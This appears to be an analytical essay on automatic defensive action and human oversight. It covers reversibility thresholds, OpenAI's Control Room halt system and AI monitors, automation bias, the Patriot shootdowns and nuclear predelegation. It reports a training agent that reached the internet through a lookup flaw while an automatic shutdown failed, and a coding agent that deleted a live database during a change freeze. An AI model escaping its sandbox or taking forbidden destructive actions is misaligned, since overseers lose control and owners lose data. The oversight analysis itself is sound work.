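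Attackers can probe a defense most easily outside the target's network. Many companies buy the same security software, and Microsoft's customers, for example, don't write the detection rules behind its automatic actions. An attacker who gets a copy can have an agent test it for weeks on the attacker's own machines without alerting anyone, then use the results against every customer with the same settings. Vendors could give each customer slightly different thresholds to make those results less useful against other customers, but they would then have to test many versions for false positives instead of one.

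## Allowing only automatic actions that can be undone

When an attacker deliberately triggers a defense, or a rule misfires, the harm depends a good deal on whether staff can undo the response. Advocates of narrow delegation therefore want software to take only reversible actions without human approval, meaning actions whose direct effects people can undo with acceptable effort and expense.

### What makes an action reversible

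How reversible an action is depends on whether staff can restore the earlier state, how long that takes, and what people lose in the meantime.

| Action | Can staff restore the earlier state? | How fast? | What is lost meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating an office computer | Yes | Minutes | The user's working time |
| Suspending an account | Yes | Minutes, once staff reach the user | Access to email, files and anything with a deadline |
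| Pausing a service | Usually | Minutes to hours | Orders, production or medical care |
| Deleting data | Only from a backup | Hours to days | Work since the last backup, and perhaps evidence of the intrusion |
| Patching a live system | Usually, if the machine still starts | Minutes to days | Whatever the machine normally does |
| Striking back at an attacker's computer | No, because the defender does not control it | Never, in many cases | Possibly a bystander's data, and peace with the other side |

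Isolating a computer is the most reversible of these actions, but an intruder whose connection suddenly drops will probably guess that someone has noticed, and reconnecting the computer can't undo that. Staff then lose the chance to watch the intruder a little longer and find out which other accounts were stolen.

A reversible action can often replace an irreversible one. Security software can move a suspicious file into quarantine instead of deleting it, and staff can copy a disk before they wipe it. The invented company's software could disconnect a laptop at once and leave the manager 40 minutes to decide whether to wipe it. Waiting does much less harm when the intruder can no longer use the laptop. Striking back has no reversible substitute, and the law forbids most private defenders to do it anyway.

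### How sure the software must be

The threshold for isolating laptops, C / (C + L), also applies to other machines. C is the cost of a false positive, and L is the loss that immediate action prevents.

Suppose L is $200,000. If isolating a workstation by mistake costs $500, the threshold is 500 / 200,500, or about 0.25 percent. If isolating a hospital server by mistake costs $100,000, the threshold is 100,000 / 300,000, or about 33 percent. If an alert has a 10 percent chance of being real, the system should therefore automatically isolate the workstation but not the server.

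The faster staff can undo the action, the lower C is. Suppose the hospital loses $20,000 for each hour the server is offline, plus $20,000 that it never recovers, such as fees for canceled appointments. If reconnecting the server takes four hours, C is $100,000. If practice and better tools reduce this to one hour, C falls to $40,000 and the threshold to about 17 percent, so the software can act on weaker evidence.

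The arithmetic supports the workstation's very low threshold, an attack probability of about 0.25 percent. At that probability, there are about 400 harmless cases for every real attack, and isolating 400 harmless workstations costs $200,000, the same amount that stopping the attack saves. Few companies would accept that many interruptions just to break even. They would also need software that can distinguish a 0.25 percent chance of attack from a 0.025 percent chance, at which each isolation costs $500 and saves about $50 on average. Canale found that his risk scores were poor estimates of probability, so a careful company would set the threshold well above the theoretical value.

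The formula doesn't include reversibility. It would allow software to permanently delete an email attachment that is almost certainly malicious, since losing a harmless one would do little harm. The best reason to require reversibility anyway is that people may badly underestimate C when they write the rule. Someone who notices the mistake can undo a reversible action and stop the losses from growing, but can't recover a database if the software has deleted the only copy.

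### A system designed around reversible steps

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system that follows the narrow view closely. It watches logins on a company's network and raises an alert when one computer makes about 25 logins within 10 seconds. It then maps the users and machines within two links of that computer. A policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses what to check next, such as the firewall or a list of known threats, and cannot give a verdict until at least two sources support it. One language model explains the result to an analyst, and another checks that the evidence justifies the proposed action.

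The only steps the software may take without a human are reversible ones, such as quarantining an email or ending a user's session. For each step it proposes, it must write an undo script that an analyst can run with one click. It also tries the step on a simulated copy of the network to find out, for example, whether the step would cut off the only server that looks up network addresses.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested only detection, the step before containment, on eight days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory that the policy had not trained on. About 91 percent of what the policy flagged was malicious, and it found 87 percent of the test attackers' activity. A 91 percent chance of an attack is far above even the hospital server's threshold, though the figure would be lower on a network where attacks are rarer.

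The median time from the first sign of trouble to a recommendation on the analyst's screen was 6.33 seconds, including 3.78 seconds for the language model to write its explanation. Raising the alert took another 2.31 seconds, but that figure depends mostly on how fast the test sent its simulated logins. They arrived at ten a second, so the 25 needed to trigger the alert took about two and a half seconds. An attacker who made only two logins a second would never set it off.

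According to the paper's summary, the 6.3 seconds cover a full cycle ending with human approval, but the detailed timings include no approval step. They therefore leave out the time a person takes to approve an action, which is 40 minutes for the manager at the invented company.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues report no results for the limit to reversible steps, the undo scripts or the simulated network. Their experiments don't show how often a script restores the earlier state, or how often the simulation predicts a breakdown that would have happened. The trained policy can only look something up or give a verdict, so it doesn't choose containment actions.

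The design also contradicts itself. One part allows software to carry out reversible containment once the second language model approves, while another requires a human to approve every change to the network. The design also classifies disconnecting a computer and shutting down part of the network as irreversible, although disconnecting a computer is one of the easiest actions to undo. If the invented company adopted that classification, its laptop rule would again require the manager's approval. A company that wants to allow only reversible actions has to list them one by one, because even people who favor the idea disagree about which actions qualify.

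Such gaps are common in this field. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) draws on 185 works to study AI agents that help run networks and cloud services. It found fairly strong evidence on agents that look up information and diagnose faults, but much less on agents that change live systems. It proposes that each increase in an agent's authority should bring stricter duties, including a plan for reversing its changes.

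### When undoing takes a person at every machine

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its security software on Windows computers. The update was a small file meant to help the software recognize new attack methods. Customers had in effect authorized such files in advance, because the software installed them without asking. Even customers who had chosen to delay new versions of the software received the file, because the delay did not apply to such files. The file made the software look for a 21st input value when there were only 20, and the computers crashed.

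CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million computers. Many crashed every time they started, so they could not download the correction. Someone had to start each one in a recovery mode, which required a 48-digit key if the disk was encrypted, and delete the file by hand. If this took 15 minutes per laptop, the invented company would need 125 hours of work to repair 500 laptops, or 25 hours for each of five technicians.

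Deleting one file restored a computer, so the update was reversible in principle. It was slow to undo because the correction had to go through the computers that the update had crashed. If the hospital in the example needed 40 hours instead of four to restore its server, C would rise from $100,000 to $820,000, and the threshold from 33 percent to 80 percent. A rollback plan should therefore work even when the action has gone badly wrong, and should not depend on anything the action might break. Microsoft's automatic isolation meets part of this requirement because it keeps the computer connected to the security service that can release it.

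Trying a change on a few machines first would also have limited the damage, and CrowdStrike promised afterwards to release such files in stages. Bilal and colleagues describe an agent that applies its changes to a small group of machines first and reverses them if trouble appears. But an update released in four stages ten minutes apart reaches the last machines 30 minutes after the first, which is slightly longer than the average breakout time.

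### Care and production that cannot wait

Reconnecting a hospital's server restores access to the records, but doctors will already have gone hours without them. The cost also depends on when the interruption happens. If isolating the server during surgery would cost $1 million, the threshold rises to 83 percent, even though the command and the way to undo it are the same. Software that has no information about whether surgery is under way will use the wrong threshold when it is.

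The example probably set L too low for the server. It used $200,000 for both the workstation and the server, but an attacker who encrypts the server also interrupts care. If acting at once would prevent $2 million in losses, the threshold for the server at ordinary times falls from 33 percent to about 5 percent. Barring software from acting on any such server may therefore be a costly precaution.

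Some industrial processes are safe to interrupt only briefly. If an aluminum smelter loses power for more than a few hours, the metal in its cells begins to solidify, and restarting production can take months. Cutting the power is therefore easy to undo after ten minutes but not after a day. An automatic time limit would help, as it does with trading halts, provided the attack is over when the limit expires. It would usually be better to disconnect the plant from the office network and let its own controllers keep running.

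### Threats that containment can't reach

Containment works on computers the defender controls. A company can block messages from an attacker's server, but the attacker's software keeps running there and can try another route. Suppose containment stops 99 percent of attempts, and the attacker makes one independent attempt a day. The chance of stopping every attempt for a year is 0.99 to the power of 365, or about 2.6 percent. Reversible containment can give the company time to fix its weaknesses, but if the company doesn't fix them, the attacker will probably get through eventually.

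Some threats don't need the victim's network. Disconnecting a hospital's laptop does nothing to stop a rogue AI system that is designing a weapon on rented servers. In the formula, L is then zero, so the threshold is 100 percent and the hospital has no reason to act. A reversible response may still exist, but only for the company that runs the servers, which can suspend the customer's account and restore it later if the suspicion was wrong.

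### Halting an AI system

AI companies are in that position with the models they run themselves. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. Each time a job needs more output, it sends a request to the software that runs the model, which checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if Control Room has marked it as stopped. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026). If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from research jobs until Control Room is working again.

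Both software and people can order a halt. AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model in the job and, depending on the risk, either alert staff or pause the job. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that monitoring calls the security team and automatically stops the job if it detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI has thus authorized the halt in advance for at least that trigger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the company's wider controls.

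OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, had earlier described a slower procedure that depended on people. A likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes sense under the threshold formula when a pause costs little compared with the loss it could prevent. If a pause costs $10,000 and could prevent a loss of $200,000, the threshold is just under 5 percent.

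A fast halt helps little if the order comes late, as an incident on September 20 showed. An AI agent being trained on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began a review three minutes later, and the job stopped two and a half hours after that. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), an automatic shutdown should have ended the run but failed. If a working shutdown had started on detection and taken 35 seconds, the job would have stopped within 16 minutes instead of about 168.

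A halt is easy to reverse, because the job can resume and the company has lost only time. What the model did before the halt may be permanent. CrowdStrike estimates that an intruding agent issues 1,500 commands an hour, so one agent could issue about 15 in 35 seconds. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem, and that many intruding agents would issue about 146,000 commands in that time. The halt also works only on a model running on OpenAI's computers. It could stop a model there that was breaking into another company's systems, but not a copy that had escaped to a server elsewhere.

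Longer pauses are more expensive. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in the summer and wrote that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to research. From September 20 to October 1, it again paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. A pause can also make earlier changes harder to undo. Two Netflix employees argue in QCon San Francisco's *The Freeze Paradox* (2026) that when a company freezes all software changes after a failure, security patches have to wait and staff may run out of time to reverse earlier changes. When the freeze ends, the delayed changes all arrive together.

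OpenAI also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If the defending models depended on the same switch as the models they were monitoring, a fault in Control Room would stop both, and an outside attacker could cause that fault on purpose.

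## Whether a human veto over automatic action is real oversight

On September 20, OpenAI's job kept running for two and a half hours after a person began reviewing it. Someone who can stop an automatic system may still act too late or stop the wrong thing, so an organization that keeps a human on the loop needs to know what that person can realistically do.

### What a supervisor needs

A veto is real oversight only if the supervisor has enough time, useful information, the competence to judge it and the freedom to refuse.

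Supervisors have enough time if the veto window is longer than a competent review takes. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, because an operator with less time would approve the machine's choice without reviewing it. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover time-critical defensive systems. That exemption is hard to avoid, since Phalanx may have less than two seconds to fire at a fast missile, but it excludes the operators who have the least time.

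During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators had full authority to intervene but lacked information they needed (CNAS, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, 2021). Someone had left a valve closed, blocking emergency cooling water, and a repair tag hid the light that showed the valve's position. Another valve then stuck open, and its light failed. The operators reacted quickly, but they took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one, and some of what they did in the meantime was wrong.

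A competent supervisor could do the job without the machine, but may still not be free to refuse its actions. That freedom depends mostly on what happens to people who refuse and turn out to be wrong. If an analyst stops a disconnection and the attack was real, everyone can see who let the attacker through, whereas the blame for approving a mistaken disconnection falls partly on the software, so an analyst who expects this will rarely refuse.

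*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article about AI in software security, proposes ways to check whether human review works. The table adapts some of them.

| Condition | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| Time | Reviews take longer than the veto window, or the queue keeps growing |
| Information | Records of past decisions lack the evidence or the machine's degree of certainty |
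| Competence | The supervisor misses planted faults when working without the machine |
| Freedom to refuse | The supervisor never overrides a machine that is known to make mistakes |

A supervisor who never overrides the machine may also have stopped paying attention.

### Forty alerts an hour

Suppose the invented company's software raises 40 alerts an hour, each with a proposed disconnection, and an analyst needs 3 minutes to review one. Reviewing an hour's alerts then takes 120 minutes, so one analyst can review only 20 of the 40 each hour.

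If every disconnection needs approval, the backlog grows by 20 alerts an hour. At the end of an eight-hour shift, 160 alerts are waiting, and the last of them will wait another eight hours, much longer than the 40-minute delay for the manager's approval.

If the software instead acts after ten minutes unless the analyst objects, no alert waits long, but half of the disconnections happen without anyone having read the alert. The company could still claim that a human supervised all 40. The analyst could keep up by spending 90 seconds on each alert, half the time a proper review takes. Two analysts could fully review every alert only if they never took a break and the alerts came evenly, but an attack can set off many alerts at once.

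### What a veto blocks by mistake

Even a supervisor with enough time will sometimes stop a proper action. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 automatic actions are mistakes, and that a supervisor catches 90 percent of the mistakes but also stops 2 percent of the 995 proper actions. The supervisor would then prevent 4.5 mistakes on average and block about 20 proper defenses, more than four for each mistake prevented.

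This veto is worth having only if a mistaken action does at least 4.4 times as much harm as blocking a proper one. It isn't worth having for the invented company's laptops, because a mistaken disconnection wastes 2 hours of work, while blocking a proper one allows perhaps 20 hours' worth of damage. The supervisor would save the company 9 hours and lose it about 400. For a missile battery near an air route, where one mistake can kill everyone on an airliner, the veto could easily be worth 20 missed shots at cheap drones.

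The veto becomes less valuable as the software makes fewer mistakes. If only one in 1,000 automatic actions is a mistake, a supervisor who vetoes 90% of mistakes and 2% of proper defenses will, on average, prevent 0.9 mistakes and block about 20 proper defenses per 1,000 actions.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, the Army psychologist John Hawley (2007) counted 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and the other two were against friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged that eight of the nine missile engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did.

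The first mistake occurred in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. on March 23. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. It seemed to be coming straight at them. When they got no reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, they fired in self-defense. The target was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending toward its base, with an IFF fault that its crew did not know about. Both men on board, Kevin Main and David Williams, died.

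The Patriot crew had little to check the symbol against. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through another battery. They also lacked the codes for a simpler kind of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

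Hawley says the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide, while the Ministry of Defence says they had about one minute, though the two may be counting from different moments. The British inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so if the crew did have a minute, they could probably have saved the plane by waiting.

Accounts also differ on the operating mode. According to CNAS, the battery was in a semi-automatic mode that required human approval for every shot, and the operator accepted the software's mistake. Kahn and colleagues also write that a person confirmed the target in some of the 2003 incidents. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* instead reports that Patriots were in automatic mode at the time and would fire unless someone overrode them.

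The British inquiry fits the first version better, since it found that the crew launched the missile. It also describes the battery as operating "autonomously", by which it means that the battery had poor links with headquarters. The Defense Science Board calls Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic" but doesn't say which mode this battery was in. A human was therefore most likely in the loop and approved the shot.

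After the Tornado's loss, some commanders put their launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing, but the software stayed in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this led to the second shootdown. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the batteries to prepare, but the software needed only a ready launcher to fire, and the first one available fired. The interceptor, searching for a ballistic missile that did not exist, hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

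The commanders had given themselves a working veto, but the order that lifted it was in effect an order to fire. Hawley writes that the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

The two inquiries treated the people involved differently. US Central Command found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed the rules and were not negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had acted as they were trained. White's father, a former combat pilot, did not blame the operators either, according to a Washington Post story in the AI Incident Database.

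Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were mistakes, an error rate of 18 percent. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only one aircraft for every 20,500 or so. The rate per engagement is more relevant to a veto, because a supervisor only has to judge the cases in which the system is about to fire. A supervisor who caught 90 percent of mistakes and wrongly stopped 2 percent of proper shots would have prevented, on average, 1.8 of the two shootdowns and blocked only 0.18 of the nine shots at missiles. That veto would have been well worth having, but the Tornado's crew died because the people at the battery had little information beyond what the software had already misinterpreted.

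### Hawley's explanation

Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defense center, asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate. He described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, answered that people are very poor at this kind of job. They can't stay alert for long while nothing happens, and when something does happen, they first have to work out what is going on. Hawley thinks it is unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

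The crews also trusted Patriot too much. The logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly. Early studies, some of them by Hawley, suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. That changed after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Later tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles, but the Army did not cover this in operator training.

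Training was the third part of the problem. Crews practiced fixed routines until they could do them quickly, and the Army's own board criticized these "rote drills" for neglecting judgment. The Army had also reduced training after 1991 and often put inexperienced soldiers in the key positions. Hawley concludes that an automated system run by a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is set to.

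Hawley had warned about this in a 1992 paper, so he had some reason to see the shootdowns as proof that he was right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system. At least some crews did have doubts, though. A CBS report quoted in the AI Incident Database describes operators who saw false missile targets on their screens and wondered whether they were real. An operator who has no other source of information and must decide in seconds can do little with such doubts.

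Afterwards, the Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, under which operators must explicitly agree to each engagement, as Hawley describes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). It also tried a larger command post, because "two people inside a van" were no longer enough. Yet when the Army tested new Patriot software with this command post, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. Hawley reported in 2017 that such mistakes continued in tests, especially when events departed from the script. These tests are better evidence for his explanation than the two accidents, because by then the Army had tried to fix the problem and crews knew about it.

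Hawley does not want a human to approve every shot. He argues that operators who distrust the system and keep intervening could be overwhelmed in a saturation attack. He wants crews to practice on hard cases so they learn when the system is reliable and when it needs checking.

### Why the Navy's approach also failed

The Navy trains Aegis crews to double-check the system, and Kahn and colleagues point out that several qualified sailors help identify each radar track. A 1991 Navy training manual warned crews that IFF equipment might not be working and told them to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that failed to reply. If there was no time for that, they had to assume the contact was an enemy.

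This skepticism did not prevent the USS Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's crew was fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark the year before. Under that stress, the sailors misread correct information from Aegis, whereas the Patriot crew in Kuwait accepted wrong information.

These accidents are too few to show which service has the safer approach. The Patriot crews also worked on a crowded battlefield, with up to 60 batteries and thousands of friendly flights. But the comparison suggests that training people to distrust the machine is no substitute for giving them a reliable second source of information. The USS Gettysburg, whose captain mistakenly fired on an American jet in 2024, had no such source while its IFF system was down.

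### Research on automation bias

Psychologists call the crews' behavior automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgment without checking it enough. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem four decades ago. The more reliable a system becomes, the less often people have to take over, so they are out of practice when they must, and the cases left for them are the hardest.

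Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later found that both experts and beginners become complacent, and that training and instructions do little to prevent this. Ghanem, who summarizes this work, adds that experts lost vigilance when the automation was reliably right and regained it when its reliability varied. An organization could therefore plant false cases among the real ones so that supervisors regularly have something to catch.

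There is much less evidence about people supervising AI. Ghanem knows of only one direct measurement of people overseeing an AI that writes code, a 2023 experiment by Neil Perry and colleagues. Participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure programs than those without one and were more likely to believe their programs were secure. But the participants were programmers using a tool, and no attack was under way. An analyst watching an AI agent defend a network has less time but may be more suspicious.

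Another reason to doubt the supervisor's 90 percent catch rate is that people and machines often find the same cases hard. Ghanem takes a formula from research on software failures and applies it to reviewers. Let b be the chance that the machine makes a mistake in a particular case, and t the chance that the supervisor would miss it. Averaged over all cases, the chance that a mistake gets through is

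E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E[b] and E[t] are the two averages. The last term, the covariance, is positive if both do badly in the same cases.

Suppose half of all cases are hard. The machine is wrong in 1 percent of hard cases and never in easy ones, so its average error rate is 0.5 percent. The supervisor would miss 20 percent of mistakes in hard cases and none in easy ones, an average of 10 percent. Because all the machine's mistakes occur in hard cases, the supervisor misses 20 percent of them, and one action in 1,000 is a mistake that gets through. Multiplying the two averages would give only one in 2,000, because it assumes the supervisor misses 10 percent of the machine's mistakes. A descending jet with broken IFF was a hard case for both the Patriot software and its crew.

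CNAS gives a reason to keep people involved anyway. Copies of the same software can all make the same mistake at once, whereas thousands of different people almost certainly won't. That protection weakens when the people have had the same training and read the same screen, and it may also weaken if they see the software's result before making their own judgment. Ghanem recommends that supervisors record their judgment first, and cites experiments by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of rule reduced overreliance. But a supervisor with 90 seconds per alert may not have time to do this.

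### How approval turns into reading summaries

Ghanem argues that human control tends to decline in stages, even if nobody plans it. At first, a person approves each action. Because the software is usually right, the person gradually stops checking, and approval adds delay with no obvious benefit. Managers then let the software act while the person watches. Eventually there are too many actions to watch, and the person gets a summary afterwards.

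*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 5 the computer acts only if the operator approves. At level 6 the operator has a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the operator. The steps between these levels are small, which makes them easy to take.

Patriot's history partly supports the argument. Its engineers added automation gradually over 25 years, and the crew went from operating the system to supervising it without a matching change in training. Computer security teams have a strong incentive to do the same. In Canale's simulation, letting software isolate suspects and close alerts cut human reviews from 76 a day to 6.

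But organizations can also reverse the drift from approval to monitoring. The Army returned Patriot from level 6 to level 5 by introducing Weapon Safe, though only after the shootdowns. Ghanem gives no data on how often the drift happens or how long it takes.

### Supervising the rules instead of each action

The usual reply is that people should supervise the system in other ways instead of judging every action. They can approve the rules, set limits on what the software may do, check a sample of its decisions, and withdraw its authority if it performs badly. Ghanem favors this approach for fast, reversible actions. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, argues similarly that the Pentagon should define human judgment over weapons across the whole process of an engagement, not by what an operator can do after switching the weapon on.

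Some evidence suggests that earlier decisions can be better. The US research organization CNA (2018) examined strikes in which soldiers had mistaken civilians for enemies, and concluded that a human decision at the moment of firing would not eliminate such errors. From 2009, international forces in Afghanistan moved some critical decisions into the planning of operations, which CNA found more successful. People still decided when to fire, though, so the Afghan case supports adding earlier decisions more than it supports removing the last one.

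Limits work best when something other than the AI enforces them. In 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database even though its users had declared a freeze on changes. The vendor responded by automatically separating live data from development data and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. For some tasks, such as patching software, a mechanical test is also a better check than a person because it can show whether the patch works. In a 2025 Pentagon competition that barred human involvement, the finalists found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted patches for 68 percent of those they found. No similar test can show whether disconnecting a laptop was justified.

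Reviewing a random sample of actions takes much less work than reviewing them all. At 40 alerts an hour, the invented company's software takes nearly 1,000 actions a day, and reviewing every one for 3 minutes would take about 50 hours. An analyst who reviewed 100 at random for 10 minutes each would need about 17 hours. If five of the 1,000 actions are mistakes, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Over five such days, it rises to 93 percent.

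By then the software has made 25 mistakes. That is acceptable if an employee loses two hours to each one and the analyst can correct the faulty rule. Reviewing actions afterward would be useless for Patriot, which made 11 engagements in the whole campaign and killed someone with each mistake. The analyst also needs to sample the alerts the software dismissed, since reviewing only its actions will never reveal an attack it ignored. Ghanem predicts that when there are a great many actions, sampling catches more mistakes than approving each one, but nobody has tested this directly.

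Withdrawing authority is the most drastic of these measures. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. This prevented a third mistake, but the Air Force often could not have given permission in time to stop a ballistic missile. In Hawley's view, the order took Patriot out of the fight, and luckily no more missiles came.

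Supervising the rules leaves named people responsible for what the software may do, and they can correct recurring faults. But it gives up the chance for someone to notice something odd in a single case before the software acts. The Tornado was following the published speed and height for returning aircraft, and the British inquiry thought a Patriot crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognize it as friendly.

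People who no longer handle individual cases may also become worse at writing the rules for them. Ghanem proposes regular practice without the machine as a remedy. The Army has struggled to give Patriot operators even ordinary experience, because it moves them to other jobs before they become fully proficient.

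## Legal authority given in advance for defense and counterattack

The invented company's manager can approve a rule for disconnecting laptops because the company owns them, but ownership doesn't give anyone the right to fire a missile or break into someone else's server. A legislature, a head of government or a commander has to authorize such acts, and can do so in advance for a whole class of them, such as firing on any aircraft that attacks a ship. The people authorized then don't have to ask each time, but they usually have to stay within stated limits and report what they did.

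### Nuclear weapons

In the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower authorized a few commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him first, because a Soviet attack might leave no time or no way to consult him. He began with weapons for U.S. air defense and signed a broader authorization in May 1957. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes the detailed instructions that followed, parts of which are still secret.

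The commanders included the heads of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic. They could act only after certain kinds of attack, including a nuclear attack on the United States, a submarine missile launch against it, and a major assault by Soviet or Chinese forces on an area abroad that major US forces occupied.

The authority lasted only until a commander could reach the president or whoever had taken over. A February 1957 draft, summarized in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (The President and the Bomb), limited commanders to the necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use immediately. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* (Office of the Historian) set out a procedure for authenticating a nuclear attack on the United States. It also required the commander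 to warn crews sent to retaliate that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. If the president turned out to be alive, he could still have recalled bombers in flight, but he could not have recalled a missile after launch.

Eisenhower worried about how far down the chain of command the authority might spread. He thought that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and the National Security Archive notes that he did not want officers such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe to have it without his specific approval. He also tightened the wording himself so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation".

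Even so, the instructions covered a broad range of attacks. Burr points out that they mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on US forces overseas. If Soviet-led forces had overrun the Americans in West Germany with tanks, the commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate even if a first strike had killed its leaders. According to Blair (1993), the general staff would activate it in a crisis by sending a radio bunker part of the codes that unlock the missiles. If equipment there detects nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the general staff, it forms an order to launch. According to HFUnderground's wiki article *Dead Hand System*, the system shuts down if the link to the general staff still works and no further sign of attack appears for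 some time, probably 15 minutes to an hour.

Accounts differ on how much the people in the bunker decide. In Blair's version, a small team carries out mechanical procedures and the rest is automatic. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a system that passes the authority to a person with a launch button. A column in West Hawaii Today (2012) about Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on such systems, also says that people make the decision, in this case a handful of duty officers. If the last two accounts are right, Perimeter keeps a human in the loop, but that person is much less senior than Eisenhower's commanders and probably has much less information.

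The United States and the Soviet Union both made loss of contact with their leaders one condition for a nuclear response, but a broken cable can also cut off contact. Eisenhower relied on a few senior officers to judge whether an attack was the cause, while Perimeter relies on sensors that detect explosions. RAND treats a false attack warning from Perimeter as one of three main ways an accidental nuclear war could begin.

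Both governments also kept these arrangements secret. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that allied governments would hear of the American instructions and restrict the use of nuclear weapons or even try to expel US forces. Secrecy probably prevented that, but it also kept anyone outside a small circle from objecting to the broad trigger. Yarynich thought it was "utter stupidity" to hide Perimeter, since an enemy who doesn't know about automatic retaliation can't be deterred by it.

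### Self-defense and automatic weapons

Ordinary military units also have standing authority to defend themselves. The US standing rules of engagement give a commander the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent (a threat to use force imminently). The commander needs no new order but may use only necessary and proportionate force.

The frigate Stark already had this authority when an Iraqi jet attacked it in 1987. The Navy's inquiry found that the rules of engagement allowed the ship to warn the jet and then defend itself without waiting to be hit. The crew had no legal reason to wait but still reacted too late. The following year, the captain of the Vincennes used the same kind of authority to fire on an airliner because he believed it showed hostile intent. These rules remove the wait for permission, but the crew must still judge whether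 an aircraft is a threat.

A force needs a further approval to have automatic weapons at all. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers US weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before the armed forces field it.

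The directive waives this review for defensive weapons that an operator supervises and that engage objects rather than people. The weapon must also be defending an occupied base, ship or vehicle against an attack that is time-critical or could saturate the defense. Phalanx fits this description well. The waiver covers much the same conditions in which automatic fire has worked best, although an operator with less than two seconds to act can hardly supervise the weapon.

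A modified version of a weapon that has passed the senior review needs a new review if it will face substantially different targets, surroundings or enemy countermeasures. This rule addresses the kind of change in conditions that defeated the Patriot battery at Dhahran. But a Patriot battery guarding an air base would probably qualify for the waiver, so the rule might not have applied to it, although the directive's general requirement for realistic testing would have.

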